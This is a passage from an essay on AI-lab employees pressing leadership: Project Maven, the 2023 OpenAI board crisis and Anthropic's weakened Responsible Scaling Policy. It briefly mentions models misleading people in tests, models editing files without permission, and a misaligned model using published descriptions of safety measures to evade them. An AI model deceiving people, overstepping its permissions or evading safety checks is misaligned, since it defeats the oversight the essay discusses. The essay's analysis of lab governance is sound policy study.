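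Neither company stopped developing more powerful models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Amodei's second essay called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its own researchers raised concerns. On the day of Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and for labs to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. These limits would bind OpenAI only once others had accepted them.

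Employees who wanted training to stop got a delay of at least six weeks at one company, tighter release rules at the other, and public support from both companies for laws that didn't yet exist. This was more than leadership at either company had offered before the summer, and the employees' demands may account for some of the difference. Someone who thinks the danger is a year or two away may still find it far too little.

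### Which demands succeed?

One hypothesis is that pressure works best when a demand is specific, requires little sacrifice from the company, is easy to check, and concerns something that staff know well. The five episodes contain six main demands to test it on.

| Demand | Leadership beforehand | Specific? | Cost to the company | Can staff check? | Do staff know the subject? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
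| Google, 2018: drop Project Maven (nearly 4,000 signatures) | Defended the contract | Yes | $9 million, perhaps much more later | Yes | In part | Google let the contract lapse in 2019 |
| Google, 2018: never build warfare technology (same letter) | Had no such policy | No: it could cover almost any military work | High, and rising | With difficulty | In part | A narrower pledge, which Google removed in 2025 |
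| OpenAI, 2024: stop tying vested equity to silence (no petition) | Says it had already found the problem | Yes | Very low | Yes | Yes, from their own papers | OpenAI gave way within a week |
| OpenAI and Google, 2026: refuse the Pentagon's terms (hundreds of signatures) | Negotiating | Yes | High: the government had just punished a rival | Hardly, on secret networks | In part | Both signed contracts; OpenAI tightened its wording |
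| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026: US government should help build tools to control the pace (1,134 signatures) | In favour | No | Very low for now | Hardly | Yes on the technology, less on diplomacy | Companies endorsed it; no new law by December |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, autumn 2026: stop training stronger models (number unknown) | Willing to slow down with others | Fairly | Very high | Yes, from inside | Yes on the test results, less on rivals | A delay at Anthropic, but no halt |

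Staff pressure over the exit agreements fits the hypothesis perfectly and got the quickest result. The two demands in the Maven letter are a better test, because the same people made them to the same executives at the same time. Google met the specific demand by letting the contract lapse, and answered the broad one with a promise that it later withdrew. The outcomes also track how much the company stood to lose by agreeing. The Pentagon's terms in 2026 were as clear a target as Maven had been, but refusing them could have turned the government against the whole company, and both OpenAI and Google signed.

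Being able to check whether a company is keeping a concession seems to affect mainly how long the concession lasts. In its first months, the pledge in Google's AI Principles may have influenced the company as much as any contract clause could have. But nobody could say exactly which projects it ruled out, and leadership could rewrite it without breaking an agreement with anyone. By contrast, OpenAI can't bring back its exit clause without showing it to departing employees, who are the people most likely to object.

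Staff expertise seems to make less difference to whether they win. Most of those who signed the Maven letter were not experts on drones or the laws of war, but they won their main demand. The researchers who wanted training to stop in November had seen the models mislead people in tests, but they didn't get what they asked for. An executive who fears losing 50 engineers fears it just as much if they are mistaken. Expertise does matter a great deal to whether a company *should* give way, so employees have reason to be careful with demands they could win without understanding the subject.

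The number of signatures also predicts little. Nearly 4,000 people at Google got one contract dropped, while a single researcher who refused to sign a form got OpenAI to change the terms for everyone who had left, with a reporter's help. Replacing leadership takes much broader support, as in 2023, when most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman.

These results may also overstate the effect of staff pressure. Companies may give way on easy demands because meeting them doesn't change much, and leadership might have agreed to some of them if employees had simply asked. A fair test would compare what happened after each demand with what would have happened without it. By that standard, ending the Maven contract may be the most impressive success in the table, because leadership had defended the contract and hoped it would grow. The endorsement of "Pacing the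 Frontier" is among the least impressive, since leadership had already agreed.

OpenAI's postponement of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that a demand can succeed even when it is expensive to meet, since holding back a finished flagship model is costly. But in that case leadership was applying a standard it had already accepted.

A petition at Meta also counts against the hypothesis, because it largely failed even though the demand was specific and staff knew the subject from their own work. More than 1,600 employees objected to a programme that recorded their clicks and keystrokes to train AI. Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes and ask for exemptions, according to People Matters' *What’s happening inside Meta’s AI division?*, but it kept the programme. The recordings were probably worth more to Meta than they looked from outside, so employees can easily misjudge how much the company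 would lose by meeting their demand.

Whether a demand succeeds may depend as much on who opposes it as on any feature of the demand itself. Google could drop Maven in 2018 without the government trying to ruin it, and no competitor was about to overtake it as a result. In 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and OpenAI announced its own contract the next day. A letter has the best chance when nobody powerful wants the opposite and no rival gains from the concession. Both conditions held in the dispute over exit agreements, but neither held for the demand to stop training.

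Competition for staff can also work in employees' favour. Amodei tells people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to let the companies they turned down know this. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, according to Mowshowitz in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. This is a chief executive's flattering account of his own company's influence, and Mowshowitz worries that some candidates may name a practice just to fit in. But like the exit agreements, it suggests that employees can easily win demands that a company can meet without falling behind its rivals.

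There are too few cases to reliably separate the effects of the four conditions, especially since the demands that were easy for the company to meet were usually also the specific ones. The sample also includes only cases that became well known. A letter that 80 people signed and leadership ignored would probably never have reached a newspaper, nor would one that succeeded before anyone outside the company heard of it.

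Still, the researcher with two weeks until launch can use them when drafting a letter. Two hundred colleagues might sign a demand that the company "put safety before speed", and leadership could agree the same day and still launch on schedule. The letter could instead ask leadership to delay the launch until the model changes files without permission in fewer than one in 1,000 long tasks on the company's existing test, and to show staff the result. Fewer people might sign, because some would think the threshold too strict or too lax. But leadership would have to answer yes or no, and everyone who signed could check whether it kept its word.

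## Was it a mistake for OpenAI's staff to demand Sam Altman's return in 2023?

In November 2023, almost everyone at OpenAI signed a letter pressing the board to bring back Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. The board agreed the next day. This was an unusual demand, because employees who put pressure on a lab usually want its leadership to be more careful or more principled. Whether the employees were right depends on what they could have known when they signed, and on what would have happened if they had waited.

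### From Friday to Tuesday

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit still controlled the commercial company that made ChatGPT. The company's operating agreement put its duty to the mission, which is to make sure that very advanced AI benefits humanity, above any duty to make a profit. So the nonprofit's directors, unlike most boards, were there to protect the mission rather than investors, and they could dismiss the chief executive if they thought he was bad for it.

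OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November. The company's announcement that day named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. The only reason the board gave was that Altman "was not consistently candid" with it. The board also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from his seat as a director. He quit the company the same day, as did three others, including the director of research, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). The four remaining directors, who had all voted for the dismissal, were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo; Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner, who researches AI policy at Georgetown University.

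Executives spent the weekend trying to negotiate Altman's return. Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* reported that Sutskever told staff on Sunday night that Altman would not be coming back. The board then replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who used to run the video site Twitch. Soon after midnight, Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group there. Some employees stayed up all night debating what to do, according to a Wired report reposted in AIPressRoom's *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*. News of their letter broke at 6:49 on Monday morning, about six and a half hours after Microsoft's announcement, according to the timestamps in The Information's *OpenAI’s PR Challenge* (2023).

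Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* printed the letter in full. Staff told the directors that they weren't competent to oversee OpenAI. They said they might follow Altman to Microsoft unless all the directors resigned, appointed two new independent directors to lead the board, and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. Nearly 500 people had signed when Neowin published the article. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever was one of them, and said he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

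The other three directors held out at first, but on Tuesday they agreed to a settlement. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their seats on the board. Toner and McCauley left the board, but D'Angelo stayed, although staff had wanted all the directors to go. Bret Taylor, whom staff had suggested in their letter, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined the board.

### What staff knew when they signed

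On Monday morning, most employees knew that the board had accused Altman of a lack of candour but wouldn't say what he had done, and that the company had its third chief executive in three days. In their letter, they complained that the board had given no written evidence despite many requests, and had told executives that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission".

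Staff quoted this remark as proof that the directors were unfit, but it may have been correct. If a company is making the world more dangerous, directors whose duty is to humanity should be willing to let it fail, though most boards could never say so. The remark was still a poor answer to 770 people who wanted to know why they might lose their jobs, because the board hadn't explained how OpenAI under Altman was making the world more dangerous.

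How much should the board's silence have counted against it? Suppose that on Friday evening an employee thinks there is a 70% chance that the board had good reasons. A board with good reasons might explain them convincingly within three days 60% of the time, since lawyers or promises of confidentiality could prevent it. A board without good reasons might manage this 5% of the time. After three days without an explanation, the employee should lower the 70% to about 50%:

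P(good reasons, given silence) = (0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.95) ≈ 0.50

These numbers are guesses, but they show how an employee could reasonably have lost confidence in the board without knowing that the dismissal was wrong. That employee would have had a much clearer case for demanding an explanation than for demanding Altman's return.

The list of signatures was also misleading. Murati signed, as Fortune (2023) reported, and so did Sutskever. Employees who saw both names could reasonably have concluded that the people closest to Altman, including one who had voted to dismiss him, now thought the case against him was weak. Later evidence suggests that Murati and Sutskever had other reasons for signing.

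### Why so many people signed

Money was one reason employees demanded Altman's return. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The sale was due to end in early December, and Fortune judged that it would almost certainly fall through without Altman. An employee with $2 million in shares who sided with the board therefore risked losing the chance to sell them, and perhaps most of what they were worth.

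In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI's lawyers said there was "zero support" for the claim that employees had acted only for money. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* reports that a former employee who had signed the demand for Altman's return called this a blatant lie. The former employee said people had millions of dollars at stake and talked a lot about what the crisis would do to the share sale. But many colleagues, the same person said, signed because they thought the company would otherwise die, although they didn't really trust Altman even then. This account supports the view that money mattered a great deal, but it doesn't show that money was the only motive.

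Toner also thought the fear of collapse was important. In The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), she said people inside the company had heard early on that either Altman would come back immediately, with a new board of his choosing, or the company would be destroyed. She pointed out that the settlement was neither. Employees who believed these were the only options might have signed because they loved their team or their work, whatever they thought of Altman.

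Some people signed because their colleagues had. A commenter on *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* said they knew a number of signatories who didn't fully support the letter but felt "overwhelming pressure", and guessed that these were a minority. Business Insider also reported that some staff felt pressured, according to Wccftech's *OpenAI employees did not want to work for Microsoft*. Toner claimed that people who had had terrible experiences with Altman feared he would retaliate if he returned. A commenter on the forum post *Why did OpenAI employees sign*, who had no inside information, noted that anyone who refused would in effect be on a short public list of people who didn't like the boss.

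Pressure of this kind can make a petition grow well beyond its real support. Suppose 300 employees sign because they want Altman back. Another 250 have doubts, but sign once they see 250 names, because by then the company seems likely to fall apart without him. A further 197 would rather stay out of it, but sign once 500 colleagues have, to avoid standing out. The petition then has 747 signatures, though only 300 people signed because they wanted him back. Nobody knows the true figures at OpenAI, and genuine support may have been much higher. An anonymous vote could have revealed how many employees wanted him back, but we can't tell from a signed public list.

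The 747 signatures were strong evidence that staff thought the company was in danger, but weak evidence about whether Altman had misled the board, since many signatories hadn't judged the question independently and hardly any could have known the answer.

### What emerged later

In May 2024, Toner said Altman had for years withheld information from the board and sometimes lied to it, which made it almost impossible for the directors to do their job. She said that they learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that on several occasions he gave them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that after she co-wrote a paper he disliked, he lied to other directors to get her off the board. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* noted that this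 last claim matched earlier reporting by The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal.

Toner said that in October 2023 two executives told the board they couldn't trust Altman and described a toxic atmosphere, using the phrase "psychological abuse". She said they sent screenshots and documents as evidence but had since tried to play down their complaints. Her claim that Altman didn't tell the board about ChatGPT looks less serious than her claim that he gave directors false information about safety checks, because OpenAI had planned ChatGPT as a low-key research preview.

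The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but not the full report. After reviewing more than 30,000 documents, WilmerHale found that the old board had dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, and that its public statement had described its reasons accurately. It found that the old board had acted within its powers but in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer, and hadn't expected to destabilise the company. WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". That is a cautious conclusion, since a board may dismiss a chief executive for much less than conduct that requires removal. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

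OpenAI has often cited the finding that the dismissal didn't arise from concerns about product safety, and Taylor repeated it when he replied to Toner. Her account is consistent with that finding, because she said that the board couldn't believe what Altman told it, including about safety, not that it thought a particular product was dangerous. A board in that position has a safety problem even if every product so far is harmless, because it wouldn't find out about a dangerous one.

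More evidence came out in the spring of 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. Sutskever testified that he had spent months gathering evidence, according to Gold and Delouya's *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (2026). He also confirmed that he had written a memo to the board about Altman. Toner testified that there was no single cause, but a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, CBS News reported in *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). Altman disagreed with the testimony against him and said he believed he was honest and trustworthy.

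Murati's evidence is the most useful for judging the letter, because she had signed it. She testified that Altman said opposite things to different people and was sometimes deceptive. He once told her, wrongly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that she did not think he was telling the truth when he said this. But she had also wanted him to remain chief executive. She had pressed the board for a fuller justification and feared that the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026). Her colleagues could therefore infer little from her signature about whether Altman was honest.

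Several of these witnesses had reasons to be unkind to Altman. Toner lost her board seat because of him, and Murati now runs a rival company. Musk's lawyers also chose much of what the jury heard. The jury rejected Musk's case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's move towards profit, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the board was right to dismiss Altman. Even so, two directors, and an executive who wanted Altman to stay, have now supported the accusation that he wasn't candid, so the board probably had serious grounds for it.

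### The argument that staff were wrong

OpenAI had a nonprofit board so that someone could overrule the company's commercial interests. Employees had many of those interests too. They owned shares, were about to sell some of them, and reported to Altman, whom the board had dismissed. A chief executive who makes employees rich is likely to be popular with them, and if such a board needs staff approval to dismiss a chief executive, it can't restrain a popular one.

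Staff also demanded more than their evidence could support. They didn't know why the board had fired Altman, so they couldn't know that it was wrong to, but 747 of them demanded that it reverse the decision and resign. Even engineers who had worked happily with Altman for years couldn't judge whether he had misled his directors, because they hadn't seen the evidence and a chief executive can be frank with his engineers while misleading the board.

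The letter may also have weakened later boards. Any director of a frontier lab who considers dismissing a chief executive now knows that within three days the staff may threaten to quit, and that the director may lose their own seat. Altman rejoined OpenAI's board in March 2024, along with three new directors. The former employee who disputed the lawyers' account said that loyalists now dominated the board and that it couldn't act as an independent check on Altman. That is one person's opinion, and the new board did set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline, but the board was supposed to oversee Altman and existed because he had returned.

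Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the company's long-term safety work, both resigned the following May, the same month as the dispute over exit agreements. *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (Goldman, 2024) contrasts that month's turmoil with the unity of the letter six months earlier. These events don't prove that safety at OpenAI would have gone better under Shear or a successor, who might have inherited a company with hardly any researchers.

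### The argument that the board had lost its claim to deference

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but that didn't oblige staff to trust its judgement. By Raz's test, safety-minded employees had reason to follow the board if doing so helped them make AI less dangerous. By Monday they had seen it appoint two interim chief executives in three days and fail to explain itself to staff or executives. WilmerHale later confirmed that the board hadn't foreseen the upheaval, and if it misjudged how its own company would react, it might well have misjudged Altman too.

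Toner gave a good reason for keeping the plan secret. She and her colleagues were sure that Altman would do everything he could to undermine them if he suspected anything, so they told almost nobody except their lawyers. But this doesn't explain why they stayed silent after Friday, when he already knew. They may have wanted to protect the executives who had confided in them, or their lawyers may have advised caution. They could still have described the kind of thing Altman had done, as Toner did six months later, or shown the evidence to a few trusted employees who could tell the rest whether it was serious. Because they did neither, they were asking staff to risk their jobs and savings without knowing what he had done.

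Second, if most of OpenAI's researchers had moved to Microsoft, they would have built much the same models under Altman, but at an ordinary company without a nonprofit board whose duty was to humanity. OpenAI's directors would have kept their authority over an organisation with hardly anyone left in it. An employee who cared only about safety could therefore have signed the letter to keep the researchers under some kind of oversight, even if they believed Altman had misled the board.

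That argument has a weakness, because the collapse would have come mainly from employees leaving. Noam Brown, a research scientist who had signed, wrote that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported. He was predicting what he and his colleagues would do, and if they had all agreed to stay for a month, there might still have been an OpenAI to govern. But no single employee could bring about that agreement. An employee who saw that 700 colleagues had already signed had to treat the threat as real, even if it existed only because each of them had reasoned the same way.

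The threat may also have been much weaker than it looked. According to Wccftech, Business Insider reported that the threat to move to Microsoft was largely a bluff. Microsoft had promised jobs only verbally, one employee doubted that it would make up for the shares staff would lose, and another said nobody wanted to work there. If 200 people had left and the rest had stayed, the board would have survived with a smaller company. But Microsoft would have gained a strong new lab, adding another competitor to the race. It's hard to say whether that would have been safer than what happened.

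### What safety-minded employees could have done instead

An employee who neither trusted the board nor knew that it was wrong could have demanded reasons first. Staff might have written that they would stay for two weeks if the board explained its decision to an independent lawyer, who would tell them whether the reasons were serious. If the board refused, they would consider leaving. This letter would have kept most of the pressure on the directors without deciding in advance whether Altman should return.

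Staff had time to pause, because the share sale wasn't due to end until early December. On Monday Shear said that one of his main aims was to investigate how the dismissal had happened, according to PYMNTS, and staff could have made their patience depend on the quality of that investigation. Waiting would have been risky, because several researchers had already left and Microsoft's offer might have drawn away more each day. A pause also works only if enough people agree to it, and by Monday morning hundreds had already signed the letter demanding Altman's return. Safety-minded staff would have had to circulate their own letter over the weekend, before signing the other one became the obvious choice.

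The staff could also have asked for different terms. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's long-term safety team, refused to sign the letter. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* recounts that he agreed the board should resign but objected that the letter didn't ask for the new board to be independent. The letter did ask for two new independent lead directors, but it didn't say who would fill the other seats or rule out a majority made up of Altman's friends. A better letter might have asked for Altman's temporary return, a board that neither he nor Microsoft chose, and a published investigation. The settlement came close to this on some points because the remaining directors negotiated for longer than the letter asked them to.

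Staff were right to press a board that wouldn't explain itself, but most of them made the wrong demand. They asked first for Altman's return and never asked for an investigation. The directors share the blame, since even a short explanation on Friday would have given doubtful employees a reason they could defend. An employee who signed late on Monday, when the outcome was nearly certain, made a smaller mistake than the people who wrote the demands, and someone who feared retaliation may have had little choice.

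### Which part of the organisation should an employee defer to?

In the disputes about Project Maven and the exit agreements, staff pressed for more restraint or more openness, but in 2023 pressure from OpenAI's staff worked against oversight. OpenAI's board had reason to fear losing researchers over Altman, just as leadership had over Maven. That threat is equally strong whether employees want a lab to be more careful or less, so safety-minded staff can't assume that giving colleagues more power over a lab will make it safer.

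The crisis also shows that advice to "defer to the organisation" can be useless. Employees who trusted leadership would have backed Altman, while those who trusted OpenAI's unusual structure would have backed the board, and both could have called themselves loyal. Deferring to senior colleagues wouldn't have settled the matter either, because Sutskever switched sides within four days.

If executives and directors disagree about how to train a model, the executives probably know more. But if they disagree about whether the chief executive has misled the directors, he can't be the judge, and employees who depend on him are badly placed to judge it too. The board is the right body to decide that question, which gives it a stronger duty to investigate properly and to tell staff as much as it can.

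The same thing could happen at Anthropic, where the Long-Term Benefit Trust selects some of the directors and most employees have a financial stake in the company. If the board dismissed Dario Amodei on a Friday with a one-sentence explanation, by Monday staff would probably be asked to sign a letter demanding his return. Because it would be much harder to think of alternatives once 500 colleagues had signed, an employee could decide now to sign nothing for a week, ask the board for its reasons, and support an anonymous vote before any public list of signatures.

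## Should staff resist when leadership weakens a safety promise?

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop developing more powerful models, regardless of what its rivals did, if it couldn't make them safe. An employee who disliked this could have organised colleagues to demand that leadership restore the promise. Whether that would have made anyone safer depends on what kind of promise it was and whether leadership would ever have kept it.

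### What Anthropic promised and what it withdrew

Anthropic built its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, on "if-then" commitments. If a model became able to do something dangerous, such as helping to make biological weapons, the company would need stricter protections against misuse and theft of the model's weights. It called these sets of protections AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail, but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. It also said it would manage its finances so it could afford to pause.

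The company could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But when it made its testing rules more flexible in October 2024, it renewed its main promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest protections are now recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It promises to delay while it has a clear lead, and also if all its rivals with highly capable models can show that they have contained the risk and Anthropic's own protections are worse. It added regular reports on the risks of its models and a public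 "roadmap" of safety goals. It will grade its progress towards these goals but doesn't treat them as hard commitments.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons when it announced the change. First, its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory studies could provide more evidence, but took so long that stronger models were available before they finished. Second, the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules. Third, one company might be unable to provide the highest protections by itself. The research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

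All this rested on the familiar argument about careless rivals taking the lead. Anthropic added that a careful company that falls behind can no longer study the most advanced models.

### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky worked with the AI-testing organisation METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky wasn't at Anthropic when it made its original commitments. But he led the work on version 3.0, had pushed for the change for about a year, and says he takes "significant responsibility" for it.

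He also admits that the old policy seemed more binding than it was. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he writes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did to keep himself from steering towards the Sirens, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

He thinks the old promise made it harder to assess risk honestly. If staff had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company would have had to stop or slow down, possibly for years. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models weren't that capable, or that protections were on track. He doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he didn't want to keep working under that pressure.

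Suppose testers estimate a 30% to 60% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and any estimate above 50% triggers a pause that costs billions. Managers will probably question every result that points towards 60% and few that point towards 30%. Without the automatic pause, the testers can report the full range, but leadership can then read an honest estimate of 60% and carry on. Another way to protect the testers would be to give the judgement to people outside the company, who lose nothing if the company pauses.

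Karnofsky also thinks that safety goals motivate people best when they are ambitious but achievable. He compares this to running five kilometres, where you get faster by trying to beat your own record than by trying to beat the world record. ASL-3 was achievable. It required Anthropic to make its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. This took work from many teams with other priorities, and he believes it wouldn't have happened without something like the RSP. People expected ASL-4, however, to require protection against state-backed attackers. Leadership thought models might well reach the relevant thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without slowing down drastically. Staff could only try long shots or make small improvements.

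He also doubts that pausing alone would persuade anyone. He expects a long period in which Anthropic can neither show that its models are safe nor convince others that they are dangerous. He thinks pausing then would make it look deluded and make it easier for rivals to raise money and recruit. He accepts that a pause could be right in some future circumstances, and has a private document describing them. Staff could reasonably ask to read it, because they can't recognize those circumstances without knowing what they are.

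He believes that no frontier lab would pause for long because of a policy like this, and that belief is the part of his case that matters most to an employee deciding whether to resist. If he is right, staff who fought to keep the old wording would have been defending a false statement, and outsiders would have gone on planning around a pause that was never going to happen.

But Karnofsky argues mainly against an open-ended pause that could last years. Anthropic could have promised something smaller, such as stopping training for 60 days whenever a model crossed a threshold and giving governments its evidence during that time. Leadership might have kept such a promise, since later that year it chose to delay pretraining by at least six weeks. Karnofsky might answer that nobody can know in advance whether those 60 days would do any good. He has very low confidence that he could write down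 the right conditions for a pause. His financial stake in Anthropic is a reason to check his arguments carefully, but it doesn't refute them.

### A promise that would have locked in a mistake

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objects to fixed commitments for a different reason, which is that research keeps changing which actions seem best. He told Wiblin that he defines a commitment as writing down an action and saying that you won't change your mind about it, and he thinks this is usually a bad idea.

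His example is the text used in pretraining. Two or three years before he spoke in December 2025, people working on AI safety often favoured adding more research papers and blog posts about alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend. They hoped this would make models better at helping with alignment research. According to Shah, opinion has since moved towards filtering such material out. One reason is that a model that reads a lot about malicious AI may come to act that way after poor training or an unlucky prompt. Another is that a misaligned model could use detailed descriptions of a company's safety measures to evade them.

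Suppose that in 2023, 400 researchers at a lab had asked leadership to promise that every future model would train on all published alignment research. The request would have been specific, within the researchers' expertise, and easy for leadership to grant and staff to check, so leadership might well have agreed. By 2025, many of the same researchers would have wanted the reverse. Leadership would then have had to choose between training models in a way its experts thought dangerous and breaking a safety promise.

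This promise is the clearest case in which successful staff pressure would do harm, though no lab is known to have made it. Nobody involved is greedy, careless or badly informed. Leadership has no private information that would help, and consulting more safety researchers would only strengthen the staff's demand.

Real policies have had milder versions of the problem. Anthropic originally promised thorough tests every three months, but changed the interval to six after finding that the schedule made teams test often instead of well. It also dropped a rule that testers should spend 1% of computing power on drawing out a model's abilities, because such specific methods can go out of date. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic's focus on preventing the theft of model weights took effort away from more ordinary security work. These examples are weaker than Shah's because they come from the company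 itself and the changes to its tests also gave it more freedom, whereas in Shah's example neither choice would obviously have saved the company money.

Shah's example is a much stronger argument against promising a particular method than against promising to achieve a goal. The 400 researchers could have asked the lab to explain, before each training run, why its choice of data made the model less likely to misbehave. The lab could then have changed its mind about alignment papers without breaking its promise. Similarly, research may change what people think makes a model safe, but it is unlikely to show that releasing unsafe models is a good idea. Shah's example has no bearing on Karnofsky's main objection to a promised pause, which is that rivals would continue.

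Staff can also ask for promises that expire. In Shah's example, a promise to use a method for 18 months and then review it publicly would have limited the damage. It would also have protected the lab from making the opposite mistake in 2025, since the researchers whose change of opinion he described may change their minds again.

### What the critics say

People outside Anthropic used its promises to decide how far to trust it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote in reply to Karnofsky that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. They said he should hold Anthropic to its thresholds. Some also told him the company would either protect itself against state-backed hackers or pause. Habryka thought such protection was unachievable, and says staff dismissed his doubts because he lacked experience in computer security.

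Habryka and Karnofsky agree that the target was out of reach, but Habryka objects that staff had used it to reassure people. He says he knew people who favoured racing China partly because they believed American labs could stop China from stealing their models.

As evidence, Habryka quoted an old exchange with Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment work. In it, Hubinger had insisted that the RSP made clear when the company would pause. He now replied that he had been answering someone who called the conditions unclear, that they had been clear in the text, and that whether Anthropic might later change the text was a separate question. He added that he had always said the approach depended heavily on such policies becoming regulation, which he now thought extremely unlikely.

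Habryka compared this to a website owner who assures a worried user that the site has committed never to share private messages, then changes the privacy policy a week later and shares them. The comparison is too harsh, because Anthropic changed its policy after two and a half years, explained why, and said it had not yet reached the higher levels. But it accurately reflects how people understand the word "commit". An employee who tells a job candidate that the company has committed to pause, and knows that leadership can withdraw the commitment, should mention that too.

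Another commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said that Anthropic had broken a meaningful promise that people had relied on when making career decisions. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what and who had acted on it. It is fair to ask for specifics, though conversations with recruits rarely leave a record. Employees who joined because of the promise could help settle the question by describing what the company told them and when.

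Critics also accuse Anthropic's leadership of misleading people about whether the company would advance the frontier of AI. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, believed that it had a policy against doing so. The writer known as Gwern got the impression from a 2022 conversation with Dario Amodei that the company would release only models weaker than the best available. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as an advance on the best existing models. Some employees have replied that holding back was the company's priority at the time but never an explicit commitment. Without a record of what Amodei said, outsiders can't tell whether he changed his mind, spoke loosely or misled his listeners.

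The evidence about Anthropic's old severance agreements is firmer. When Sam McCandlish acknowledged the bans on criticism in 2024, he said that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention having signed them. Habryka called this false, because the agreements he knew of plainly forbade people from mentioning it. Neel Nanda, who had signed one, confirmed that his was very explicit. McCandlish may have had other agreements in mind. Anthropic now promises that people may reveal that any such clause exists.

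Some people had never expected the company to keep its promise to pause. An earlier commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause until its safety measures were good enough. The commenter had the impression that many employees hadn't thought about this and expected more caution than was plausible, or even wise while others raced ahead. Mowshowitz quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who reacted to version 3.0 by claiming that he had been right to call the policy "empty".

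A safety promise can lead a company to prepare for years and still fail to restrain it when it would have to stop. If Karnofsky is right that the policy led Anthropic to build protections it would otherwise have lacked, "empty" is too strong a word for the promise to pause. But that promise was supposed to matter when pausing would hurt the business, and the company withdrew it before that happened.

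A smaller change in May 2025 looks more suspicious. About a week before Anthropic released the first model that needed ASL-3 protections, it narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that people seeking biological weapons were more likely to trick the model than to steal it, and that few employees could carry out such a theft. Karnofsky has said that staff had disagreed about whether the old standard covered such insiders, and that stopping them wouldn't have been realistic in the time available. The explanation may be right, but the same reasons applied six months earlier. When leadership relaxes a standard just before a launch, staff should ask whether it would have done so if the company had been on track to meet it.

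### OpenAI's 20%

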